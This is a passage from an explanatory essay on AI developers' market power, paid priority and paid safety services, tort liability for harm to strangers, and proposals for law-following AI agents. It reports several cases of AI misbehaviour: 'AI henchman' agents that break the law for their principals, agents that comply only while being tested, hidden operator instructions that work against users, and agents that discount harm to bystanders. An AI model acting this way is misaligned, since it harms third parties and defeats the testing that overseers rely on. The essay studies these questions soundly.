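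The case shows that a developer can do this, but the damage is harder to judge. Windsurf lost some users but survived. OpenAI never completed the purchase, another startup bought Windsurf, and Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude when Ramzanali and Rajan wrote. They also cite an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, that is closer to a dispute over a queue. It found that a large cloud computing company had given a startup's requests for scarce chips lower priority to serve its partner, a big AI developer.

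A customer may not notice if a developer makes their service worse without cutting it off. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an opinion piece critical of Anthropic, says that the company at first secretly weakened Claude Fable 5's answers for people it detected doing research on language models. The piece adds that after users objected, Anthropic agreed to tell them about the restriction but kept it in place.

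Ramzanali and Rajan include a sample bill, which borrows much of its wording from section 202 of the Communications Act. The bill would forbid unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers in price, access, speed or reliability. A developer short of computing power could not give priority to its own apps or those of companies it had invested in. Developers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on priority and refusing service. They could still offer different levels of service at different prices, but *Net Neutrality for AI*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's short version of the proposal, explains that they could not discriminate among customers who had bought the same level.

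In July 2026 Ramzanali asked senators to consider such a rule, though he called the lessons of telecommunications history "far from perfect analogs". Europe's Digital Markets Act already stops the largest technology platforms from favouring their own products. But Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, note that the European Commission decided not to extend the act to generative AI services.

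### Can customers simply switch?

Mark MacCarthy argues in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) that a startup that loses one model can often use another. He notes that rival models had become similarly good at coding and that many startups already used cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. An AI company that cuts off a competitor might therefore fail to stop it. An internet provider has a stronger position, because a website can reach a Comcast household only through Comcast.

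MacCarthy still supports the rule. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing products, while Google and OpenAI have narrower bans on using theirs to develop competing models. If all three enforced their terms strictly, a startup might have few good choices left. Wheeler (2026) argues that developers of closed models lock in the companies that build on them, and points out that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue even though open ones are cheaper. Lock-in could explain those figures, but customers may also simply think closed models are better.

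Ramzanali and Rajan have another answer to the argument about switching. Even if the leading developer keeps changing, each leader may have unusual power over its customers for a few months. They call this a "serial monopoly". In a fast-moving market, a startup that has only a second-rate model for those months may never catch up.

Competition could also weaken the rule in court. Ramzanali and Rajan say that it would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. But judges have used the same wording from section 202 to excuse unequal treatment of customers who could go to other companies, as they did with Verizon's haggling in Cleveland. Anthropic could also argue that Windsurf, which was about to belong to its main rival, was not in a similar situation to its other customers. To be sure of preventing such cut-offs, lawmakers would have to forbid them explicitly.

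Another difficulty is that developers sometimes have good reasons to treat customers differently. The sample bill lets them act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats, and refuse to serve companies controlled by hostile governments. It doesn't clearly let a developer restrict a lawful use of its model that it thinks is too dangerous for most customers. The developer would have to persuade a regulator or a court that the restriction was reasonable, and its competitors would have a strong incentive to argue that it was only protecting its business.

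### Who would be protected

The rule would protect the operator that built Ana's app. If the developer of the app's model launched a rival assistant, the developer could not give that assistant quicker answers or a lower price. Ana would benefit indirectly from having more apps to choose from. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator says the general public also gains from competition between AI apps.

Like the carrier rules, it would not help the restaurants or the couple who wanted Ana's table, because they are not the developer's customers. It would even entitle every competing app to equal access to the models that let Ana's agent hold ten tables.

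A rule against discriminating among customers also wouldn't change how much weight a model gives to harming third parties. Suppose a developer sold a model that treated every injury to a third party as half as serious as it really was. If all customers got the same model at the same price and speed, the developer would not have discriminated against any of them. Net neutrality has the same limit, because an internet provider that carries every website's traffic equally complies with it even if some of those websites harm other people.

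### How AI companies sell speed

AI companies already sell priority, and the sample bill would generally allow it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in February 2023, offering access at busy times and faster replies for $20 a month. In 2025 it began offering businesses priority processing at a higher price and "flex" processing at a lower one. Anthropic has a Priority Tier for businesses that commit to buying capacity in advance. In early 2026 it introduced a fast mode, which gives quicker answers from the same model at a higher price. Both companies have offered a 50% discount on batches of work that can wait up to 24 hours.

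These products affect other customers in different ways when computing power is short:

| What the customer buys | Effect on customers with standard service |
|---|---|
| A place nearer the front | They wait longer |
| More computing power for each request | They wait longer unless the company adds machines |
| A discount for accepting delay | They wait less |

A discount can produce the same queue as a surcharge. If three quarters of the users in the earlier example accepted a discount to wait 5 minutes so that the rest waited 1 minute, the waits would be the same as when a quarter bought priority. But the people waiting longer would have agreed to it in return for a lower price. Batch discounts can also reduce the average wait, because they move work from busy hours to times when machines would otherwise be idle.

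The sample bill would require a company to publish its policy on priority, but it would not limit how long customers without priority might have to wait. A rule modeled on European internet law could fill this gap by allowing an AI company to sell priority only if it had enough computing power to keep its standard service as fast as before.

But extra capacity would not end the competition between customers. Ben gains little from a shorter wait if Ana's agent still gets the last table. A faster server only helps other people book before the couple who have no agent.

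## What happened when rescue and safety features were sold by subscription?

A subscriber can wait ten minutes instead of one for a chatbot's reply and still get it, but someone whose house is on fire can't wait for help in the same way. Towns and companies have still sold rescue and safety equipment as optional extras, sometimes because nobody had found another way to pay for it. In four well-known cases, people who hadn't paid went without quite different things.

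| Case | What was for sale | What someone else went without |
|---|---|---|
| South Fulton, Tennessee, 2010 | Fire protection at $75 a year | A service the homeowner had not bought that year |
| Lake County, Illinois, 2023 | Tracking for a stolen car | A service the owner had not renewed, needed by her child |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | Private fire crews | Possibly a share of the public water supply |
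| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | An optional cockpit gauge | A warning that worked only if the airline bought the gauge |

### A house outside the city limits

Gene Cranick lived in Obion County, Tennessee, outside the city of South Fulton. On 29 September 2010 his grandson was burning trash near the house when the fire got out of control. The family called 911, but the operators said Cranick wasn't on their list, according to MSNBC (2010). People outside the city had to pay South Fulton's fire department $75 a year to be on it. Cranick had paid in earlier years and said he forgot. The family lost the house, everything in it, three dogs and a cat.

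*Authorities Stand By Decision to Allow House to Burn* (Hatton, 2010) reports that firefighters came to protect a neighbouring house, whose owner had paid, once the fire threatened to spread. The department refused an offer to pay on the spot, according to *Tennessee Family's Home Burns to the Ground as Firefighters Stand and Watch* (Blackburn, 2010). Like the New York water company whose hydrants failed, the department had not started the fire. But once firefighters arrived, they had water within reach of the burning house, so helping would have required few extra resources.

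The fee existed because Obion County had no fire service of its own. *Pay for Spray Fire Protection Policy* (2018) explains that it was one of two counties in Tennessee without one, and that city taxpayers funded the eight municipal departments. In a report from KIOS (2012), one resident saw no reason for people in town to pay for those outside it.

A second house burned in the same way in December 2011. According to KEYJ's *Why Did Tennessee Firefighters Let a Home Burn*, Mayor David Crocker told reporters that if the city made an exception for one house, no one would pay the fee.

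### Can a fire department send the bill afterwards?

Crocker was worried about free riders, people who benefit from something that others pay for. If firefighters put out every fire, a homeowner can skip the $75 annual fee and still expect rescue. If enough people do this, the department runs out of money and can't protect anyone.

The argument works well against letting people pay the annual fee during the fire. In an invented example, a department serves 1,000 rural homes at a cost of $75,000 a year, and one home in 200 catches fire each year. A $75 fee from every household covers the cost. If people pay the $75 only when their house is on fire, the department collects $375 a year from five fires.

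The firefighters' union called the department's inaction "incredibly irresponsible". The department could instead charge non-subscribers much more afterwards. The Rural Blog's *County expands fee for firefighting* (2010) reports that subscription departments typically bill non-subscribers who need help. Five other departments in Obion County had answered every rural call and asked for $500, according to NWTN Today's *Departments need funds before fires* (2010). Hornbeak and Troy collected about half of what they billed, and Samburg about 30%. In the example, five bills of $500 would raise $1,250 if half the owners paid.

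So the mayor had a point about money, but those departments were charging very little. In the example, the department would have to charge $15,000 per fire to recover its whole cost from the five fires, or $30,000 if half the owners never paid. Many people would rather owe that than lose their home. Someone who offers to pay the full cost of a rescue, including a share of keeping the department ready all year, is not a free rider. The department may doubt that it will be paid, but a legal claim on the owner's land could help.

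In March 2012, South Fulton's commissioners voted three to two to answer every fire within five miles of the city and charge non-subscribers $3,500. Jeff Vowell, who voted for the change, told WKMS that this was still "punitive enough" (*South Fulton Adopts New Fire Subscription Service*, 2012). The charge may not be punitive enough on average, though. If a non-subscriber has a one in 200 chance of a fire each year, it costs them an average of $17.50 a year, much less than the $75 annual subscription. Some people would still subscribe because they would struggle to find $3,500 after a fire.

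The city seems to have kept its subscribers. The Current's *Special Called Meeting, City of South Fulton Commission, July 1* gives rules, apparently from 2024, that set the fee at $100 a year for each property. The first call is free and later ones cost $750. Properties without a subscription have separate terms. The rules don't show how many people pay, but the scheme was still running more than a decade after the policy of letting houses burn ended, which counts against Crocker's prediction.

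A fire tax would remove the free riders, and a family that forgot to pay it would get a penalty instead of losing its home. Cranick's son wanted one, and in 2010 the county commission agreed to put one on the ballot. But the county later decided against a tax and left the service to the cities, according to WBBJ's *Obion County Makes Changes for Fire Coverage*. By then the county clerk had stopped collecting subscription fees because of worries about liability.

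Some residents may prefer to keep the $75 and risk a fire, and a tax takes away that choice. But their choice can also affect their neighbours. Cranick's neighbour had paid, and the department still let the fire next door grow.

### The boy in the stolen Volkswagen

In February 2023 a pregnant woman in Lake County, Illinois, was getting her two-year-old son out of her car when a man attacked her and drove off in it with the boy inside. The man had arrived in a second car, and one of the two cars ran her over as they drove away, according to Fortune (2023).

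The car had Car-Net, a Volkswagen service that could locate it. *Atlas Shrugged* (Harper's, 2024) gives the family's account. A sheriff's deputy explained the emergency to a Volkswagen representative, who confirmed that the company could find the car. But the free trial had expired, and the representative wanted $150 before giving the location, which detectives paid. The boy survived unharmed.

In its defence, Volkswagen said the representative had seriously breached its process, WhichCar reports. The company didn't claim that payment should come before a child's safety. In March it announced changes to Car-Net, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Volkswagen announces Car-Net changes after Libertyville car theft with child inside* (2023).

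The free-rider defence is much weaker here than in South Fulton. Some owners would stop paying for tracking if Volkswagen located every stolen car free, but hardly anyone would cancel because the company makes an exception for kidnapped children. Switching on a tracker already in the car also costs very little. Privacy would be a better reason to refuse, since a caller who claims to be a deputy might be a violent ex-husband. That risk is a reason to verify the caller's identity, which a $150 payment doesn't do.

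The boy also hadn't turned down a subscription. Cranick could have paid his own fee, but a two-year-old depends on his parents to renew and on how the company treats him if they don't. An AI agent answering Volkswagen's phones could make the same mistake as the representative if its instructions covered expired accounts but not emergencies.

### Private crews and public hydrants

Insurers in California send private fire crews to customers' homes because saving a house is cheaper than replacing it (CalMatters, 2025). Some owners hire crews themselves. When fire reached Pacific Palisades in January 2025, the developer Rick Caruso brought in firefighters from Arizona to protect his shopping centre. Arango and Kamin (2025) report that he called for private water trucks after nearby hydrants went dry or lost pressure. The shopping centre survived, but homes and small businesses around it were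 destroyed.

The neighbours had a public fire service with public hydrants, and the worry was that private crews would leave less water for them. Firefighters were already reporting low pressure on the first evening, according to CalEPA's *Palisades Fire and Water Supply Analysis* (2025), and by 9 January the city's fire department said its crews had stopped using hydrants altogether. Pierce, Gorman and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Have Hydrants Run Dry*, describe early headlines from many outlets declaring that the hydrants had run dry or the water supply had failed.

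Caruso's trucks can't have caused that failure, since he called them in response to it. Whether a private crew takes water from others depends on its source. Suppose a water main can feed four hoses, and the public commander places each one where it will save two houses on average. If a private crew takes over one of the four connections to guard an insured house, that hose saves one house instead of two. If the crew brings a tank filled elsewhere, it can save the insured house without taking any protection from the neighbours.

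California has regulated private fire crews since 2018, mainly to keep them from interfering with public firefighters. The law, as described in Chico News & Review's *Private firefighters are increasingly popular with insurers*, requires crews in an evacuation zone to check in with the public incident commander and leave if told to. It also bars them from using the public firefighters' radio frequency and requires them to mark their vehicles as non-emergency. It doesn't forbid them to connect to public hydrants, although a commander who can order a crew to leave can presumably also tell it to disconnect.

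Supporters point out that private fire crews do more than guard mansions. *Private firefighters don't just serve the rich and famous* (Dyos, 2025) describes them working alongside public firefighters. Caruso says his crew also tried to save nearby homes, but failed. Even a crew that protects only its customer can help the neighbours, because a house that doesn't catch fire can't spread it to the one next door. This makes a private crew with its own water more like a sprinkler system than like paid priority for a shared service.

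Caruso later pledged $5 million to the fire department's foundation. As the fires burned, state legislator Cecilia Aguiar-Curry said fire agencies were looking at whether the 2018 law needed changes.

### A warning that came with an optional gauge

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a cockpit alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional feature that most passengers had never heard of. The plane has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If they disagree, one is probably wrong, and the alert is supposed to tell the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air plane and an Ethiopian Airlines plane. Both crashed, killing 346 people, and neither had a working disagreement alert.

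Boeing meant the angle-of-attack disagree alert to be standard on every 737 MAX, although it is often said to have charged extra for it. The option it sold was a gauge that displayed the angle of attack. But the software Boeing received linked the alert to the gauge, according to the statement published by ASDNews (2019), so the alert worked only on planes whose airlines had bought the gauge. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019) reports that about a fifth had.

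Boeing's engineers found the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company decided the mistake didn't affect safety and told neither the airlines nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It informed the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, according to AINonline's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). In December 2018, three months before the second crash, an internal safety review again found no safety problem.

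Most airlines therefore turned down the gauge without knowing that they were also giving up a warning. Fortune's *At Boeing the Flap Over One Tiny Light Indicates Much Larger Flaws* (2019) reports that Southwest had ordered its planes without the gauge, but had it installed on all of them after Boeing explained the problem, even though Boeing promised that a software fix was coming.

Boeing maintained that pilots didn't need the alert because their procedures and training relied on other instruments. Its page *737 MAX software updates* says the company "doesn’t put a price on required safety features", but doesn't specify who decides which features are required. In 2017, Boeing made that decision itself. The alert might not have saved either plane, since it doesn't tell pilots how to respond. But Indonesia's accident investigators later listed its absence as a contributing factor in the Lion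 Air crash, partly because the alert could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor.

In April 2019, Boeing announced that every new 737 MAX would have a working disagree alert whether or not the airline wanted the gauge, and that owners of existing planes could activate it, according to Defense Mirror's *Boeing to Include ‘Disagree Alert’ on all 737 MAX airplanes* (2019).

Nobody in this case was a free rider. The passengers had bought tickets, and an airline that didn't buy the gauge wasn't using a warning that other airlines had paid for. The problem was that the airline decided whether to buy it, while passengers and crew shared the danger. An airline has reasons to avoid crashes, including the loss of its plane, but it can only weigh the risks it knows about.

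### Brakes for people outside the car

An airline passenger can at least pick another airline, but a pedestrian can't buy better brakes for the car that is about to hit them. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Some systems detect only other vehicles, while others also detect pedestrians.

In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required automatic brakes on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029, rather than leaving the choice to buyers. The brakes must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that the rule will save 362 lives over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles, including 238 in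 crashes with pedestrians.

NHTSA had earlier relied on a voluntary pledge by carmakers and on safety ratings, which help buyers choose safer cars. The agency doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian braking as quickly as other features, because pedestrian braking protects "someone other than a vehicle occupant". A buyer who cares only about the people inside the car has little reason to pay for it.

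The pledge, which 20 carmakers made in 2016, set a low standard. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers. The tests involved another vehicle, not a pedestrian. Carmakers have since gone beyond the pledge, and IIHS, which began rating pedestrian braking in 2019, reports that today's systems can typically detect people on foot. This may be because buyers care about pedestrians, or simply because they like cars with good ratings.

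The automatic braking rule will cost an estimated $354 million a year, mostly for software, or about $24 a car if Americans buy 15 million cars a year. Carmakers could easily sell such software by subscription, but pedestrians' safety would then depend on which drivers signed up. The rule prevents this, and it also bans switches whose only purpose is to turn the automatic braking off, except for law enforcement. As with a fire tax, no buyer can opt out of paying.

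NHTSA's calculation in effect gave strangers a harm weight of 1, because it valued each of the 362 lives at about $11.9 million whether the person was in a car or on foot. The agency also considered requiring cars to brake for pedestrians while turning, which would have saved the equivalent of about 40 more lives. It left that requirement out because it estimated that the extra equipment would cost more than the added safety was worth. Even when everyone counts equally, some people may go unprotected because protecting them costs too much, but not because someone else is the customer.

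The president of the carmakers' trade association said the rule would make cars more expensive without really improving safety, and the association sued over it in January 2025. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands for now. The agency says the technology has progressed less than it expected, and that 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for evidence on how often the systems brake without cause, which could endanger people in the car and in the traffic behind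 it.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and carmakers had more than five years to prepare. By NHTSA's 2024 estimates, the delay would lead to about 720 deaths, about 480 of them pedestrians, if no car in the two extra model years met the standard. The real number should be lower, because NHTSA expected many cars to comply early. But pedestrians stand to lose the most from the wait for brakes that work in the dark, since 77% of pedestrian deaths happen then.

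## May a supplier legally count harm to strangers for less?

A pedestrian injured because a car had faulty brakes can usually sue the manufacturer, even though he bought nothing from it. His claim falls under tort law, which determines when someone must pay for injuring another person, whether or not they have a contract. Tort law mostly applies after an accident, although safety regulators can require better brakes beforehand. 150 years ago, a stranger injured by a faulty product often had no claim against its manufacturer.

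### A wheel with weak spokes

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected a claim by a man hurt when a mail coach broke down, because the defendant's contract to supply the coach was not with him. Courts in New York adopted the same requirement of a direct contract, known as privity. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) describes how this rule barred people from suing a careless manufacturer unless they had bought directly from that manufacturer.

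Judges made exceptions for obviously deadly goods. A company that mislabeled a poison had to compensate a customer who bought it from a druggist. Judges later extended the exception to a badly built scaffold and to a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant.

Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer. He was driving at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to its immediate customer, the dealer.

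In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) rejected this argument, 12 years before he ruled for the water company in *Moch*. He pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. Buick had designed it to go 50 miles an hour, given it three seats and sold it to a dealer who would resell it, so the company could foresee that a weak wheel would injure other people. Cardozo held that in such cases the duty to take care comes from the law, not from a contract.

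Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. The wheel's manufacturer had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of them known to be defective before the accident, and he thought the majority had extended liability further than any earlier case. Cardozo did limit the duty to dangers that were probable, not merely possible, and he left open whether the makers of parts owed the same duty. MacPherson was also not a bystander, since he had paid for the car, though he hadn't paid Buick.

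### The driver coming the other way

Bystanders won a clearer victory in California. In April 1962, six weeks after Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a Rambler station wagon, it swerved across the road into Anna May Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose. Under California's rule of strict liability, manufacturers already had to pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if they had been careful. But it was unclear whether the rule covered people like Waters, who had neither bought nor used the product.

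The trial judge threw out both women's cases, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously revived them. Peters (1969), in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, reasoned that buyers can at least look for defects and choose a reputable manufacturer and seller, while bystanders ordinarily can do neither. He concluded that if the law were to distinguish between them at all, it should protect bystanders more.

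That is an argument for a harm weight above 1, but the court only gave bystanders the same right to sue as drivers and passengers. It also let bystanders sue the dealer, partly because a dealer can press the manufacturer to make safer cars. The company behind Ana's app could similarly press the developer of its model.

Half of Peters's reasoning fits software less well, because Ana can't inspect an AI model for defects any more than her neighbours can. But she can read reviews, try the agent on small tasks and switch to another if it seems careless. Her neighbours may not know the agent exists until it injures one of them.

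### How much care is enough?

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant was careless, so courts need a way to decide how much care is enough. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge.

In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the ropes that held six barges to a New York pier, and soon afterwards the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier and no one else was aboard. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

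Hand started from the danger to other people's boats. A barge that breaks loose is a menace to everything around it, so the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that it will break loose, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of taking adequate precautions. The owner is liable for skipping a precaution if

B < P × L

The court held that someone should have been aboard the barge during working hours. Because the owner would have been liable to others for leaving it unattended, he also had to bear part of his own loss, a third of the damage from the sinking.

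Hand offered the algebra only as a way to make the idea clearer, and he put no numbers into it. But numbers show what a harm weight would do. Suppose an agent is arranging a delivery of gas cylinders to a customer's restaurant. With an ordinary carrier, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an explosion that would cost the customer $100,000 and the neighbours $400,000. A specialist carrier would remove the risk for an extra $300. The expected loss is

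P × L = 0.001 × ($100,000 + $400,000) = $500

which is more than $300, so the agent should use the specialist. If it counts the neighbours' losses at a quarter, the figure becomes

0.001 × ($100,000 + ¼ × $400,000) = $200

and the agent wrongly picks the ordinary carrier. Over 1,000 deliveries it would save $300,000 on carriers, and could expect one explosion costing $500,000. It would make the same mistake at any weight below one half. Asking the customer to decide would not solve the problem, because a customer who considers only his own losses would pay no more than $100 for the specialist.

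In Hand's test, L is the whole loss, whoever suffers it, so the test allows no discount for harm to people who are not customers. If a company's records showed that it had counted harm to neighbours at a quarter of the full amount, the neighbours would have good evidence of the company's negligence.

The prospect of paying damages can lead even a selfish company to give harm to strangers full weight, but only if the victims collect. Saving $300 would then expose the company to an expected $500 in claims. If the customer always recovered his losses but only one in four of the neighbours' claims succeeded, the expected bill would be $200, less than the saving. The company would then pick the ordinary carrier, just as a power company might skip an upgrade that mainly protected people who couldn't sue.

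Strangers may also go uncompensated even when a supplier gives full weight to harm to them. If the specialist cost an extra $600, the supplier could reasonably use the ordinary carrier, and the neighbours would have no negligence claim if the cylinders exploded. Strict liability helps them in some cases, but they would have to show that a defective product caused the explosion.

### Following orders is no excuse

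*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that human agents have to obey only lawful instructions, and are personally liable for unlawful acts even when their principal ordered them. Their employers may have to pay as well, under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*. If a manager tells a courier to run red lights and the courier hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the courier and may also be able to sue the employer. The courier's personal liability is a reason to refuse the order.

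This arrangement doesn't work well for software. An AI agent owns nothing, so the cyclist can't collect damages from it, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason of its own to refuse. The employer's liability is also less certain, because *respondeat superior* applies only if the employee has committed a tort, and a court would first have to accept that the software's act was a tort.

A legislature could give an AI agent a fund for paying its victims, separate from its developer's money. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that Spanish investment funds have their own assets and can be sued, even though they are not legal persons. The agent's fund would have to be large enough, however. A $50,000 fund would cover only an eighth of the neighbours' losses from the gas explosion.

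Victims can otherwise seek compensation from the people behind the agent, but it may be hard to tell whose orders it was following. Riedl and Desai note that a company deploying an agent can give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's. If the company running Ana's app told the agent to use the cheapest carrier whatever the risk, she might never know, and it would seem unfair to make her pay for the damage from the explosion.

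An American court has been willing to treat the supplier itself as an agent. Job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers, alleging discrimination. The court let their claims proceed on the theory that the screening tool had acted as the employers' agent, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Workday may be directly liable to the applicants even though they were not its customers. The court has not found that Workday discriminated.

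### Agents that refuse to break the law

Because the threat of a lawsuit can't deter an AI agent, O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring developers, at least where the stakes are high, to build agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals order it. The agents would have legal duties but no rights.

The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. It would still avoid violations that were likely to get its principal into trouble, just as a drug smuggler may obey the speed limit to avoid attracting the police. For example, it would hire the specialist gas carrier instead of the ordinary one only if the neighbours could probably sue and win.

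O'Keefe and colleagues expect henchmen to sell well unless the law discourages them. Most people would be horrified if their agent seriously hurt someone for their benefit, but many might not mind if it cut a few corners. An agent that refuses to do so is less useful to its buyer, so its developer may lose customers to developers whose agents will.

AI systems can already read statutes and judgments, so under the proposal the agent could look up the relevant law instead of following a programmed list of rules. In unclear cases, it could predict how a court would rule, without considering whether it could bribe the judge. It would not have to obey every law perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about murder than about jaywalking, and they include "basic tort law" among the most important areas, along with central parts of criminal and constitutional law.

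Including tort law matters for strangers because carelessness is often not a crime. An agent that only avoided crimes might still hire the ordinary gas carrier. An agent that also followed basic tort law would have to take reasonable care, and so would have to count the neighbours' $400,000 in full.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the standard should be the law rather than moral values, because AI developers are too small and unrepresentative a group to choose values for everyone. Laws come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about their meaning. The researchers are most confident about the proposal for government agents, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A regulator would test these agents before allowing their use. They are unsure how much to require of private agents like Ana's, but suggest that developers could at least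 be required to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

### Objections to law-following AI

Scholars have taken the idea seriously but have not agreed on it. More than forty discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to report a consensus.

Agents may not obey the law reliably. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models ordinary office requests that they could carry out either legally or illegally under European Union law, in areas such as data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55% of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38%. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant laws and telling it to comply made almost no difference. Newer models may do better, and the figures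 leave out runs in which the model never used the necessary tool. But nobody had asked these models to break the law, so obedience to a bad principal does not explain the failures.

An agent might also obey the law only while someone is testing it, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". A henchman could therefore pass a test before deployment, so she suggests continued monitoring afterward. She also argues that O'Keefe and colleagues never show that making an agent obey the law is technically easier than giving it good values.

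Loopholes are a further difficulty. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI all the world's financial information and laws and tells it to pursue "maximum profit legally". The predicted result is new tricks, some beyond human understanding. An agent could avoid this by following the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Hernandez Delgado replies that working out the purpose takes moral and social judgment, which brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. This seems right for hard cases but less so for easy ones, since people with different values can still agree on why running a red light is illegal.

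Existing laws may also be wrong for agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. Ana's ten tables are an example, because an agent could legally carry out the same plan for every customer who asked.

Many laws also depend on what a person intended or knew, and it is controversial whether an AI system intends anything. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that agents could avoid the forbidden act itself. If an agent never makes false statements to obtain someone's property, it doesn't matter whether it would have known they were false.

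They themselves also worry that if every agent followed the courts' latest interpretation, one judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once. A mistaken ruling that people might have ignored, or appealed against while carrying on as before, would take effect everywhere.

### New rules in Europe

Lawmakers have also been deciding who pays when AI agents cause harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates its 1985 rules on defective products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive now counts software as a product and entitles any natural person harmed by a defective product to compensation, whether or not they bought it.

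The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, but not to those already on the market before then. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start one day earlier.

DataGuidance explains that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and that a company that puts its own name or trademark on a product can count as one too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people without proof of fault. If Ana lived in Lyon and a defect in her agent caused the gas explosion, an injured neighbour could claim against both the operator and the developer without showing that either had been careless.

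Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can still be liable after the sale for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, as long as it controls the software. This matters for agents because a developer can change how millions of them behave overnight.

Member states have to write the directive into their own law, and on the matters it covers, they may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's. Some are late. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

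The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for trying again. Incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate, including over who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before its commercial release. An agent in testing may have no paying customers, so strangers could be the main people at risk. The product rules may not help them if the agent is not yet on the market or in service. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

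### New rules and cases in the United States

California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. In the gas example, the operator could no longer argue that the agent chose the carrier on its own and nobody else was to blame. The operator would not be automatically liable, because the neighbours would still need a valid claim, such as one for negligence or a defective product.

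American courts are only beginning to apply the ordinary rules to AI. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on the theory that its product was defective or its developers negligent. PYMNTS also cites a law firm's warning that a vendor and a business can agree on who will pay for harm, but that their contract does not bind consumers or regulators. This is the principle of MacPherson, under which Buick and its dealer could not have agreed to leave drivers without a claim.

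A customer's permission may not be enough either. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a shopping agent that logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to stop temporarily because Amazon had not authorised the access. Perplexity's appeal is pending. The ruling supports the view that a paying customer can't consent on behalf of a third party. But the third party was a giant company protecting its website, and the ruling could help Amazon shut out rival agents that its own customers want to use. It would do little for a restaurant if Ana's agent telephoned to book a table.

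### Harms the law leaves out

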